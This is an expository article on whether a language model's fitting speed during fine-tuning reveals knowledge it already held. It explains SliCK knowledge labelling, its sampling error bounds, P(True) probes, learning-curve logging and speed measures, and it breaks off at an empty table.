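# Fitting speed on known and unknown examples during fine-tuning

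## What fine-tuning changes, and why fitting speed might reveal it

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to make a general model answer questions, follow instructions or do some narrower job. The examples often include both facts the model could already state at least some of the time and facts it could not state at all. The model fits the known facts faster, learning to give the right answers for them early in the run and for the new facts much later, even though it sees both equally often.

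Two questions that Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, put to Google's PaLM 2-S model make this concrete. One asks for the capital of Toledo District, in Belize. The right answer is Punta Gorda, and before any fine-tuning the model gave it under some prompts and gave Belmopan, the national capital, under others. The other asks where Benedict is, and the target answer is Hubbard County, in Minnesota. The model offered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never Hubbard County. Now put both questions, with their answers, into one fine-tuning set. In a typical run the model settles on Punta Gorda within a few passes through the data, while it still misplaces Benedict, and reaches Hubbard County many passes later. (The timing for these two is an illustration. Gekhman and colleagues tracked whole groups of examples,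 and found that the model fitted the facts it had never produced substantially more slowly than the rest.)

When a model fits an example quickly, it may have already had the answer stored, with fine-tuning only bringing it out, but the speed alone does not establish this. If it did, anyone could use a training log to separate what the model already had from what the training added. Explaining why it doesn't requires a few basic concepts.

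### Probability, loss and epochs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to improve these predictions over a very large body of text. As a by-product, the model learns facts, strongly if they appear often in the text and weakly or not at all if they are rare. Fine-tuning continues the same kind of adjustment on a smaller set of examples.

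The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. As an invented example, suppose the pretrained model gives "Punta" a probability of 0.30 after the question about Toledo District, and "Gorda" 0.90 after "Punta". The answer then has probability 0.27. If the model gives "Hubbard" 0.0005 after the question about Benedict, and "County" 0.80 after "Hubbard", that answer has probability 0.0004. An example's starting probability is the probability of its target answer before fine-tuning, so these two examples start at 0.27 and 0.0004.

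The loss on an example is minus the logarithm of that probability. With natural logarithms, it is 1.3 for Punta Gorda and 7.8 for Hubbard County. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain the loss as the length of the message a sender would need to transmit the right answer to a receiver who has the same model. That length is about 1.9 bits for the first answer and 11.3 bits for the second.

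In each training step, the optimizer computes the loss on a batch of examples and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. An epoch is one full pass through the training set, so the amount of training in an epoch varies between studies. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, trained a model on 800 pairs of a medical term and its catalogue code, such as ataxia and HP:0001251. They wrote five wordings of each pair, which made 4,000 training items. With batches of 32, an epoch took 125 steps and included every fact five times. "Learned by the third epoch" therefore means fifteen exposures in that study, but would mean three in a run with one wording per fact.

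### From probabilities to answers

The same model can look knowledgeable or ignorant depending on how we draw answers from its probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which a setting called temperature adjusts. At temperature T, the sampler raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so a higher temperature gives improbable tokens a greater chance of being drawn.

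Suppose that, under one prompt, the first token of the Toledo District answer is "Belmopan" with probability 0.60, "Punta" with 0.30 and a third name with 0.10. Greedy decoding produces "Belmopan" every time. Sampling at temperature 1 starts the answer with "Punta" in 30% of draws. At temperature 0.5 the three probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so "Punta" still appears in about one draw in five. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

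So a model can store a fact that it does not give as its top answer but that sampling or another probe can reveal. This is latent knowledge. A Known example is a question and answer pair that the pretrained model sometimes answers correctly under repeated sampling, and an Unknown example is one that it never answers correctly. The Toledo District example is Known, and the Benedict example is Unknown. "Known" here refers only to these sampling results and does not imply belief or understanding.

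During fine-tuning, an example counts as fitted when the model gives the target as its top answer, and the fitting time is the number of steps or epochs until this first happens. The target only has to be more probable than any other answer, so its probability can still be well below 1, and the loss usually keeps falling afterwards.

Training accuracy is the share of training questions that the model answers correctly, and test accuracy is the same share for questions outside the training set. When the questions are about facts, training accuracy can rise without any rise in test accuracy. Learning where Benedict is doesn't help the model answer a question about the capital of some other district, so if the test questions concern other facts, the model has to answer them from what it learned in pretraining. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations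 and How to Fix It*, used this to measure learning and forgetting separately. They trained on Known and Unknown facts together and kept a third group of known facts out of the training data. They used accuracy on the Unknown training facts to measure how well the model learned new facts, and accuracy on the held-out facts to measure how well it retained old ones.

### Elicitation, new learning and memorization

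Elicitation is fine-tuning that makes a model use or state what it already stored during pretraining. For example, a model's answers might have varied between Belmopan and Punta Gorda before training, but be Punta Gorda under every prompt afterward. Besides affecting how the model answers geography questions, such training may teach it what kind of response is wanted in general. A pretrained model continues text, and "What is 2 + 2?" has many plausible continuations, including "4" and "a simple addition problem" (an example from Donoway and colleagues). A handful of training examples can show the model which kind the questioner wants. Kaplan and colleagues accordingly treat rising accuracy on Known training facts as the model learning the question-and-answer format.

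New learning is fine-tuning that stores content the pretrained model did not have. If the model places Benedict in Hubbard County after training, and also does so when asked which county a visitor to Benedict would be in, it has learned something new.

Memorization means fitting a training example without being able to handle rewordings or other uses of the same fact. A model that answers "Hubbard County" to the exact training question but goes back to "Louisiana" when the wording changes has memorized the example. Training accuracy cannot distinguish this from new learning, so studies such as *FineTuneBench* (2024) test fine-tuned models with rephrased questions. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi use "memorization" more broadly, for any improvement on facts in the training set, whether or not it survives rewording.

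The line between elicitation and new learning is less sharp than the examples suggest. A language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability above zero, so it could in principle produce nearly anything. At a starting probability of 0.0004, Hubbard County would appear about once in 2,500 samples at temperature 1, and an experimenter who drew enough samples would classify the example as Known. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) addresses this by defining a model's accessible support as the behaviors it can practically produce with limited sampling, search and training. Elicitation is training that shifts probability within this set, and capability creation is training that enlarges it.

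Li and Liu describe supervised fine-tuning as multiplying the pretrained model's probability for each answer by a factor, which is the answer's probability in the training data divided by its probability under the pretrained model. When the data contain one right answer, the factor for that answer is one over its starting probability. That is about 3.7 for Punta Gorda and 2,500 for Hubbard County, and the logarithms of these factors are the two starting losses, 1.3 and 7.8. As the starting probability approaches zero, the factor grows without limit, and Li and Liu place the boundary of elicitation there. The change is gradual at all finite values, so anyone who applies the distinction in practice has to choose a cutoff and state it.

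### When the teacher is weaker than the student

The distinction matters partly because it affects who can obtain a capability. Donoway and colleagues point out that someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a latent capability, whereas one that training must supply from scratch is harder to obtain.

Another reason comes from attempts to supervise models more capable than their supervisors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed studying this problem with a small model in place of the human supervisor. Their procedure has three steps.

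1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. Its answers on fresh examples become the weak labels, and its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels.
3. Fine-tune the larger model separately on correct labels, to get a ceiling for comparison.

The score is the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling that the student recovers, or (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak). With a supervisor at 60% accuracy, a student at 75% and a ceiling of 90%, the score is 0.5. The set-up is still in use. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) refers to an earlier experiment in which the company had its model Claude look for effective ways to use weak models as teachers.

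Burns and colleagues hoped that the weak labels would elicit knowledge the student already had. They reasoned that a model that can write complicated code should also have some representation of whether the code does what the user asked for, so the supervisor would not need to teach it this. The student could instead learn to imitate its supervisor, errors included, because the training rewards imitation.

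Fine-tuning can also combine elicitation with new learning. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a theoretical case in which the teacher contributes a specialized skill and the student contributes harder skills from its own pretraining. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) presents a simplified model in which pretraining narrows the right feature down to a small region of the student's internal space, and the weak labels help to find it there. Awano and Suzuki call this elicitation, though one could equally call it a little new learning on top of a lot of stored structure.

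Final accuracy cannot show which of these happened. The student at 75% may have stored everything it needed during pretraining and used the labels for little more than identifying the task. Or it may have started with nothing useful and learned the rule from the labels, because most of them were right and the supervisor's scattered mistakes averaged out. Beating the supervisor is therefore not proof of prior knowledge. Burns and colleagues note that a weak model's errors depend on the example and are not scattered like random noise, which makes the second explanation less likely in their experiments but does not rule it out. The ceiling, which they describe intuitively as everything the strong model knows, doesn't help much either, because the ceiling model trained on correct labels and may have learned from them as well.

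They also suspect that many of their test tasks, such as simple science questions, appeared in some form in the pretraining data. That would make elicitation more likely on those tasks, but we can't infer from this what happens on tasks that the pretraining data never covered.

### The inference from speed

The course of training might show whether fine-tuning elicited stored content or taught something new, even if the finished model doesn't. Several proposals for telling the two apart measure how much it took to produce an improvement, on the assumption that eliciting stored content should take little. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts the parameters that training has to change. Donoway and colleagues measure information. They add up the loss on each training example when the model first sees it, then subtract the finished model's average test loss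 multiplied by the number of training examples. Their measure applies to a whole dataset, while fitting time applies the same idea to a single example by counting the steps or epochs needed to fit it. Someone training a student model on weak labels that nobody can check would want to make this distinction for each label.

The inference that would deliver it goes as follows.

1. Models fit known content fast.
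2. This model fitted this example fast.
3. So the model already knew the content of this example.

This argument is invalid as it stands. Copper conducts electricity, but a wire that conducts electricity may be aluminum. The conclusion requires the converse of the first step, that models already knew the content they fit fast, and the first step doesn't imply this.

A model can fit an example early without already knowing the fact in it. Suppose half of the location questions in a fine-tuning set have the answer "Hubbard County". The model will soon produce that answer for almost any place name, so it will fit the Benedict example early even if it had never stored anything about Benedict.

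The first step does support an inference in the other direction, from slow fitting to unknown content. This inference would be certain if models always fitted known content fast. But the evidence for the first step is about group averages, and a group that is fitted fast on average can include examples that are fitted slowly, so even this safer inference gives only a probability.

The converse is that models rarely fit Unknown examples fast. Establishing this requires looking at how fitting times vary across Unknown examples and what makes some of them short, because measurements on Known examples alone cannot establish it.

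## Deciding what the model knew before training

To measure how fast a model fits Unknown examples, an experimenter must use the pretrained model to determine which examples are Unknown before any fine-tuning. If the experimenter instead labeled examples Known because the model fitted them early, knowledge and fitting speed would be perfectly linked in any dataset.

The labels also have to come from the model that the experimenter is about to train. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi stress that latent knowledge depends on both the model and the term, so a code that one model has partly stored may be absent from another. Nobody has a list of what a model has stored, so every labelling method has to probe the model, and each method has its own errors.

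### The SliCK procedure

Gekhman and colleagues introduced SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), the probe that later studies have copied or adapted. Its premise is that a model knows an answer if it generates that answer when prompted with the question. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had already measured knowledge this way in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, as the fraction of correct answers among samples at temperature 1. SliCK also varies the prompt and divides knowledge into categories.

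The questions come from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata facts that consist of a subject, a relation and an object. For each relation, such as occupation or place of birth, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw ten random sets of four solved questions about the same relation. Each set forms the start of a "4-shot" prompt. One such prompt gives the occupations of four people, among them a film director and a philosopher, and then asks for the occupation of Ron Konopka (geneticist). The solved questions show the pretrained model what form an answer should take.
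2. Put the question to the model after each of the ten sets and record the greedy answer. This gives 10 greedy answers.
3. With each of the ten prompts, also draw 16 answers at temperature 0.5, choosing every token from the 40 most probable. This gives 160 samples.
4. Mark an answer correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly.
5. Compute the fraction of correct greedy answers, P(T = 0), and the fraction of correct samples, P(T > 0), and read off the category.

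| Category | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | P(T = 0) = 1 | Every greedy answer is correct |
| MaybeKnown | 0 < P(T = 0) < 1 | Some greedy answers are correct, but not all |
| WeaklyKnown | P(T = 0) = 0 and P(T > 0) > 0 | No greedy answer is correct, but at least one sample is |
| Unknown | P(T = 0) = 0 and P(T > 0) = 0 | No answer of either kind is correct |

The top three categories make up Known. Suppose the question is what kind of work Scott McGrew does, the reference answer is "journalist", and the model gets 0 of 10 greedy answers and 3 of 160 samples right. The two fractions are 0 and 0.019, so the example is WeaklyKnown. It would have been MaybeKnown if one greedy answer had been correct, and Unknown if all the samples had been wrong too.

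Labelling one question takes 170 generated answers, and labelling the whole dataset took more than 15 million. Of the 81,700 training questions, 19,528 were labelled HighlyKnown for PaLM 2-S, 20,674 MaybeKnown, 13,825 WeaklyKnown and 27,673 Unknown.

### What zero hits can prove

If each draw independently has probability p of producing the correct answer, the model misses all 160 times with probability (1 − p)^160. This equals 0.05 at p ≈ 1.9%, so getting no correct answers rules out a rate above 1.9% with 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out a rate of 1%. A fact with a 1% rate would get no correct answers in about one labelling run in five, and two runs would give it different labels roughly a third of the time.

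The real bound is looser, because 16 draws share each prompt and a prompt that leads the model to a wrong answer tends to do so on all 16. The standard correction divides the number of draws by 1 + 15ρ, where ρ is the correlation between draws from the same prompt. With ρ = 0.1, the 160 draws are equivalent to 64 independent ones and the bound rises to 4.6%. If the prompt fully determined the answer (ρ = 1), they would be equivalent to only ten, and the bound would be 26%. Gekhman and colleagues found that the choice of solved questions affects the answer, even within one relation, so ρ is above zero. Every question in a relation also uses the same ten sets, so an unlucky selection shifts many labels in the same direction. For a fixed number of samples, it's better to use more prompts with fewer draws from each.

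### Temperature and rare answers

The bound also applies to the hit rate at temperature 0.5, which can be far below the hit rate at temperature 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between any two tokens. An answer that stands at 1 to 12 against its main rival at temperature 1 stands at 1 to 144 at temperature 0.5. (For answers of several tokens the squaring applies at each step, so the odds between whole answers are not exactly squared.)

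The table below shows this calculation for one-token answers, assuming that one wrong answer has probability 0.60 and that the remaining probability is split among other wrong answers at 0.01 each. The last three columns give the chance that all the independently sampled answers are wrong, in which case the fact would be labelled Unknown if the greedy answers were wrong too.

| Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 | 160 draws at 0.5 all miss | 160 draws at 1 all miss | 50 draws at 1 all miss |
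|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7% | 1.3% | almost never | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 33% | 0.03% | 8% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 84% | 4% | 36% |

When there is a dominant wrong answer, SliCK labels most facts with a starting probability of 2% as Unknown, and the 1.9% bound at temperature 0.5 corresponds to a starting probability of about 8%. Squaring lowers the right answer's share of samples only if another answer is more probable. If the right answer is the most probable of many candidates, the lower temperature makes it more frequent, but greedy decoding would have found it anyway. Sampling is also limited to the 40 most probable tokens, so a token ranked 41st or lower can't appear however many samples the experimenter draws.

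The Unknown group therefore mixes facts that start with a probability of practically zero and facts that start at a few percent. An experimenter can separate these without more sampling by computing the probability the model assigns to the reference answer under each prompt. This probability has no sampling error, but it covers only one wording of the answer.

### Wording and guesses

Exact match never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. To see how often this happens, Gekhman and colleagues read 100 answers that had failed the match, half from greedy decoding and half from sampling. Of these, 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases of the right answer, and 4 were either more specific or less specific than the reference. With a sample of 100, the true share of wrong answers among those that fail the match could plausibly be between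 about 83% and 95%.

That is reassuring about individual answers, but less so about labels, because a single correct answer is enough to make a fact Known. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are correct, and 6 of those 20 use the reference wording. Over 98% of the answers that fail exact match are then truly wrong, but exact match has found only 30% of the correct ones. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) estimated the share of correct answers that exact match finds, using four relations and three instruction-tuned models. It found between 19% and 40% of the correct sampled answers, depending on the relation. Their prompts contained no solved questions, so the wording probably varied more than it does under SliCK, but a fact would be labelled Unknown under either method if the model always used another form of the name. They instead used a second language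 model as a judge, which accepted all the correct answers in their human-checked sample but also accepted a few wrong ones.

A simpler remedy is to accept any output that contains the reference answer. *Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) did this when applying SliCK to Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. This method allows extra words but still rejects synonyms, and it can accept wrong answers, such as "Nigeria" when the reference answer is "Niger".

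Guessing causes the opposite error, labeling a fact Known when the model never stored it. A model that picked at random among 200 countries, with no limit on tokens, would have a 55% chance of naming the right one at least once in 160 draws. For this reason, *Inside-Out* classifies questions about countries, capitals, languages and occupations as easy to guess, and questions about spouses, authors and record labels as hard. The medical codes in Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's study are harder still to guess, because the ontology has almost 19,000 terms, each with its own code.

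The type of question also affects how many facts fall into each category. In Gekhman and colleagues' training data, 5% of questions about which country a place is in are Unknown, compared with 53% of questions about where a person was born. If an experimenter compared all Known with all Unknown examples, any difference in speed could come from the country questions, where a few answers recur often. Gekhman and colleagues avoided this by drawing the same percentage of Unknown examples from every relation.

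### Do the labels hold up?

The main check on SliCK is to test the fine-tuned model on facts it never trained on. The model should still fail on those that are truly unknown. Gekhman and colleagues made sure that no subject or object appeared in both the training and test sets, fine-tuned the model on several mixtures, and found that accuracy on Unknown test facts never exceeded 3.2%. Li and colleagues got a similar result, about 2%, with Qwen2-7B.

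Gekhman and colleagues conclude that at most about 3% of the Unknown labels are wrong. That doesn't quite follow, because a fine-tuned model can still fail to give a fact that it has stored. When they trained on the natural mixture of categories and stopped early, the model answered only 14.1% of WeaklyKnown test questions correctly, although sampling had produced the right answer to every one of those questions. Its accuracy on Unknown questions was 1.8%. If the Unknown group contained some facts stored about as weakly as the WeaklyKnown ones, and the model never answered the rest correctly, those facts could make up about an eighth of the group (1.8 / 14.1). Lucky guesses would lower that estimate. The low accuracy on Unknown questions supports the narrower claim that the group contains few facts that fine-tuning readily brings out.

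Even a 3% labelling error matters when testing whether models fit unknown content fast. Among 1,000 examples labelled Unknown, 30 would contain content the model had already stored. If the model fitted 50 of the 1,000 early in training, those 30 could account for most of them.

Some labels also change by chance. Li and colleagues labelled the same untrained model twice and found that 9% of HighlyKnown facts and 22% of MaybeKnown facts changed category. They merged WeaklyKnown and Unknown to save computation, and 5% of that merged group became MaybeKnown on the second run. After they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on MaybeKnown facts alone, 11% of the merged group had moved up. They attribute such gains to the model inferring facts from related ones. But relabelling alone can account for about half of this movement, and some of the rest may be stored facts that the training made easier to retrieve. Because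 they merged the two categories, the retest doesn't measure how stable the boundary between Known and Unknown is. Someone running a speed test should relabel a subset of examples from both sides of that boundary before training starts.

### P(True): recognizing an answer instead of producing it

Sampling tests whether a model produces an answer. Another approach is to show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and measure the probability it assigns to "true". Kadavath and colleagues introduced this quantity, P(True), so that models could evaluate their own answers. Gekhman and colleagues applied it to the reference answers and classified a fact as Unknown when P(True) fell below a threshold.

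The comparison with SliCK covered every possible P(True) threshold. When the two methods labelled the same share of test questions as Unknown, the fine-tuned model answered far more of P(True)'s Unknown questions correctly than SliCK's, so P(True) had put more facts the model could access into that group. Accuracy on SliCK's Unknown questions also rose when it used fewer than ten prompts, which supports using varied prompts.

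Gekhman and colleagues call their comparison preliminary. Its criterion, whether the model generates the answer after fine-tuning, is close to what SliCK already measures. This matters more than the lack of solved examples in their true-or-false question. Kadavath and colleagues found that solved examples give models better calibrated probabilities when judging their own answers, but trying every threshold, as Gekhman and colleagues did, removes the need for calibration. In Kadavath and colleagues' results, solved examples also did little to improve the ranking of correct above incorrect answers.

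*Inside-Out* instead measured how often a model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one for the same question. In every setting, P(True) did better on this measure than the probability of generating the answer. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its designation with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B had almost no chance of generating the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", but gave it a P(True) of 0.98. It also gave the wrong answer "BMW Group" 0.98, so a high score for the right answer is weak evidence that the model knows it unless plausible wrong answers score lower.

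The two probes work best together for labelling. SliCK is the better basis for the main split between known and unknown examples, and P(True), compared across rival answers, can flag Unknown examples worth rechecking. Neither probe detects every fact a model has stored, since some do not appear even in 1,000 samples.

### Later variants

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi drew 50 samples per term at temperature 1 and counted the term as latent knowledge if at least one sample gave the correct code. They called the latent knowledge high if at least 10% of the samples were correct, and moderate otherwise. If none of 50 independent samples is correct, the upper bound on the probability of a correct answer is 5.8%, three times the bound for 160 samples. However, this bound applies directly to the model's unaltered probabilities. As the table above shows, 50 samples at temperature 1 can miss fewer weakly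 stored facts than 160 samples at 0.5. Because the codes are almost impossible to guess, even one correct sample is strong evidence of latent knowledge.

Kaplan and colleagues kept SliCK's categories but prompted the model 20 times per question, each time with three randomly chosen solved examples. More prompts make the extreme categories stricter. If the greedy answers to 10 random prompts are all correct, we can be 95% confident that at least 74% of such prompts would give the right answer. With 20 prompts, this rises to 86%. They then trained only on HighlyKnown and Unknown facts, leaving out the two categories between them. This removes most borderline cases, but the gap in fitting speed between the two extremes will tend to be larger than the gap across a whole dataset.

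They also kept only relations in which at least 30% of the facts were HighlyKnown. Four remained: the country a place is in, capitals, the language of a work, and a work's country of origin. *Inside-Out* classifies all four as easy to guess. Some facts may therefore be labeled Known because the model guessed correctly, and the Unknown facts may disproportionately be those for which the obvious guess is wrong.

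### Real or invented unknown facts

All these difficulties come from trying to show that a model lacks a real fact. An experimenter could avoid them by inventing facts, which can't have appeared in the pretraining data. Gekhman and colleagues considered this but rejected it, because each way of inventing a fact changes what the experiment measures.

The first option is to give a real subject a false object, for example by training the model to say that Barack Obama was born in London. The model may already have stored Honolulu, in which case training has to override that answer. This may not take the same time as learning a fact for which the model had no stored answer.

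The alternative is to invent the subject as well as the fact. The model then has no existing knowledge that competes with the new fact, but this case is unusual because most new facts in fine-tuning concern subjects the model has already seen. For example, a model may have seen a person's name many times without storing where that person was born.

Experiments by Kaplan and colleagues show that the form of an invented name also matters. They made up some place names by recombining pieces of real ones (Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena) and others from random characters (Loc_fcfb46ee), then assigned each place a real country. The model learned both kinds completely, but after 10,000 invented facts, accuracy on known facts outside the training set had dropped by 10.3 percentage points with the name-like places and by 2.1 with the random ones. After a million facts, the drops were 39 points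 and at most 4. Names with one or two random pieces fell in between. The experiments measured forgetting, not fitting speed, so they don't show that the model learns one kind faster. But the results mean that invented facts are not interchangeable with each other or, presumably, with real ones.

Real Unknown facts are better for the main comparison because they resemble what fine-tuning data contain and their label errors can at least be estimated. Invented facts are more useful as a control on the labelling. If an experimenter runs SliCK on invented places before any training, every correct answer must be a guess, so the share labelled Known estimates how often guessing alone produces that label. The estimate is specific to the relation and, to some extent, to the names, since a name like Bergadena may suggest that the place is in Italy.

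## Recording learning curves and putting a number on speed

Once the labels are fixed, the experimenter fine-tunes the model and has to record when it fits each example. Taking too few readings or averaging carelessly can hide much of the gap between Known and Unknown examples.

### What to log and how often

The experimenter takes a reading by pausing training and testing the model on every example. Each reading should include the log-probability of every token in the target answer, whether greedy decoding produces the target, and how many times the model has trained on the example. The first reading has to come before any training because it gives the starting probability. Also testing each example in a wording left out of the training set helps to detect memorization later.

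A single forward pass, which runs text through the model without updating it, gives both the log-probabilities and the result of the greedy check. The experimenter feeds in the question followed by the target answer. Greedy decoding would have produced that answer if and only if each of its tokens, including the end token, is the model's most probable next token given the text before it. The model doesn't have to generate anything, but a correct answer worded differently from the reference fails the check.

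Readings take little compute. In Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's set-up, reading 800 facts in one wording would take 800 forward passes. An epoch trains on 4,000 items, each needing roughly three times the compute of a forward pass, so a reading adds about a fifteenth of the compute of an epoch.

Reusing the predictions already made during training takes even less compute. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) did this with image classifiers in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, checking each image only when it came up in a training batch. This gives one reading per example per epoch, at a step that varies between examples, and misses any changes between readings.

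Testing once per epoch is too coarse for known facts. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tested their model after every epoch, and the facts with high latent knowledge took a mean of 1.0 epoch, or 125 steps. A fact fitted at step 10 and one fitted at step 120 would look the same in their log. Rounding up to whole epochs also shrinks the ratio between fitting times for Unknown and Known facts. If Known facts take 0.3 epochs and Unknown facts take 5.3, they are recorded as 1 and 6, and an eighteenfold difference becomes sixfold.

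Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, took readings every 100 steps and at the end of each epoch, for a total of 39 over five epochs. With epochs of only 125 steps, that schedule would be too coarse at the start. It's better to space the early readings geometrically, for example after steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 125, and then take one or two per epoch. Including the reading before training, the first epoch then has nine readings, which together take about as much compute as 0.6 of an epoch of training.

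Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, advise anyone who takes readings every few steps to ignore those from before the optimization stabilizes. A speed test needs those early readings, since the model may fit many Known facts in those steps. But the model also learns the answer format during this period, so an example can start to count as fitted just because the model has stopped answering in full sentences. Donoway and colleagues suggest dealing with format separately, by putting solved examples in the prompt or teaching the format before the main run.

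### Four measures of speed

Suppose the model's greedy answers for one example over eight epochs are wrong, right, wrong, wrong, right, right, right, right. The first correct answer comes at epoch 2, which Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi use as the fitting time. The answer stays correct only from epoch 5 onward.

The first correct answer can be a fluke, and more frequent readings give more chances to catch one. Fitting times based on it therefore aren't comparable between logs with different schedules. The time from which the answer stays correct avoids most flukes but depends on when the run ends. If training had stopped after epoch 4, this example would have had no lasting fit, while an example that is correct only at the final reading counts as a lasting fit. A reasonable compromise is to require three correct readings in a row and date the fit to the first of them.

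Both of these measures don't capture progress that hasn't yet changed the greedy answer. If the probability of Hubbard County rises from 0.0004 to 0.2 while another county remains more likely, the loss drops from 7.8 to 1.6, but the example still counts as unfitted. The log-probability of the answer does capture this progress. It has no natural cutoff for counting an example as fitted, but a probability of 0.5 is convenient because an answer above it is always the greedy answer.

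The area under the loss curve summarizes the whole run. Steele computes it as the average loss over all T readings:

AULC = (1/T) × [ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + … + ℓ(T)]

where ℓ(t) is the example's loss at reading t. A lower value is meant to indicate faster learning. The trouble is that the area depends heavily on where the curve starts. Take one example whose loss goes 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and another whose loss goes 7.8, 3.9, 2.0, 1.0, 0.5. The averages are 1.1 and 3.0, so the area ranks the first example as faster, although the second improved far more and ended lower. An experimenter who compares Known and Unknown examples by area will find a gap even if training moves both at the same rate. (When readings are unevenly spaced, each one also needs a weight equal to the number of steps it covers, or the crowded early readings dominate.)

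For the main comparison, the easiest measure to interpret is the point in training at which the first of three correct readings in a row occurs. The log-probabilities are also worth keeping, because any correction for the starting probability requires them.

### Answers of several tokens

Greedy decoding doesn't always find the most probable whole answer. Suppose that, after some training, the model gives "Hubbard" a probability of 0.30 and then "County" 0.95, so Hubbard County has a probability of 0.285. The model gives "Lake" 0.35, split evenly between Lake County and Lake of the Woods County, both in Minnesota, so each has 0.175. Greedy decoding picks "Lake" first and misses Hubbard County, even though it is the more probable answer. Either definition of the top answer works if the experimenter applies it to every example. The greedy one is simpler and matches what a user would see at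 temperature zero.

Averaging the loss over tokens can also mislead, because easy tokens lower the average. The starting loss for Hubbard County is 7.8 in total but 3.9 per token, because "County" is easy to predict after "Hubbard". The medical codes in Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's study all begin with "HP:". A model soon learns this, so the average loss would fall for every fact, including those whose digits the model hasn't begun to learn. Recording the loss for each token lets the experimenter leave out the shared part. Longer answers also have more tokens to get right, so Known and Unknown examples should be matched for length.

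### Answers that the model loses again

Toneva and colleagues gave the standard definitions for learning and forgetting individual examples. A learning event occurs when the model's answer to an example changes from wrong to right between two readings, and a forgetting event occurs when it changes from right to wrong. An example is unforgettable if the model learns it and never gets it wrong again. In CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, 31% of the images were unforgettable in all five runs. Images that the model learned later tended to have more forgetting events (rank correlation 0.56).

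The same happens with facts. In a second experiment by Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 43 of the gene-related codes counted as known before training, and the model got 24 of them wrong at some point during fine-tuning. They analyzed this loss as a separate event with its own timing. That is better than adjusting the fitting time, because when a model fits a fact and how long it retains the fact are separate questions.

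Forgetting counts turned out to be useful for finding bad labels. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed the labels of 20% of the CIFAR-10 images, the relabelled images were the most forgotten, and none of them was unforgettable. Swayamdipta and colleagues extended the idea to language tasks, with three statistics for each example:

- **confidence**, the mean probability of the labelled answer across epochs;
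- **variability**, the standard deviation of that probability;
- **correctness**, the fraction of epochs in which the model's answer matches the label.

They plotted confidence against variability to make a map of the dataset, and suspected that examples low on both were often mislabelled. To test this, they flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, and trained a simple classifier to recognize the flipped examples from their confidence. They then ran the classifier on the original data and reread a sample of the examples. Of those it had flagged, 67% were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others.

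In a speed test, a wrong reference answer looks much like an unknown fact. The model is unlikely to produce it under sampling, so the example gets the label Unknown, and the model then fits it slowly. Some of the slowest Unknown examples may therefore be errors in the dataset, so a sample of them is worth checking by hand.

In more recent work, Steele's area under the loss curve ranks examples in almost exactly the reverse order of cartography's confidence, so the two are close to interchangeable. Steele also compared the area with disagreement among 100 people who had judged whether one sentence follows from another. In all 25 conditions, the model was slower to fit examples that people disagreed about, though the correlations ranged from only 0.06 to 0.43. Steele also cites Mandal's work identifying conditions in which cartography's measures become unreliable.

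Steele's more surprising result is that the loss on the most disputed examples generally rose during LoRA training but fell during full fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices instead. The models chose among three labels, so the result may not carry over to facts. But it means that whether a model ever fits an example can depend on the training method, and Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used LoRA.

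Random variation between runs also matters, so anyone who wants to interpret the fitting times of individual examples should average several runs. Toneva and colleagues found that forgetting counts from two runs with different random seeds had an average correlation of 0.89, which rose to 0.98 when they compared totals from two sets of five runs. Swayamdipta and colleagues report correlations of at least 0.75 for their measures. By the standard formula for averaging repeated measurements, using five runs would raise 0.75 to 0.94.

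### Examples that the model never fits

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's model had not learned 28% of the facts when its training run ended after 20 epochs. Such examples are censored, meaning we know only that their fitting time is longer than the run. The table below shows ten invented examples from a run of 12 epochs, including two that the model did not fit in that time.

| Example | Label | Epoch fitted |
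|---|---|---|
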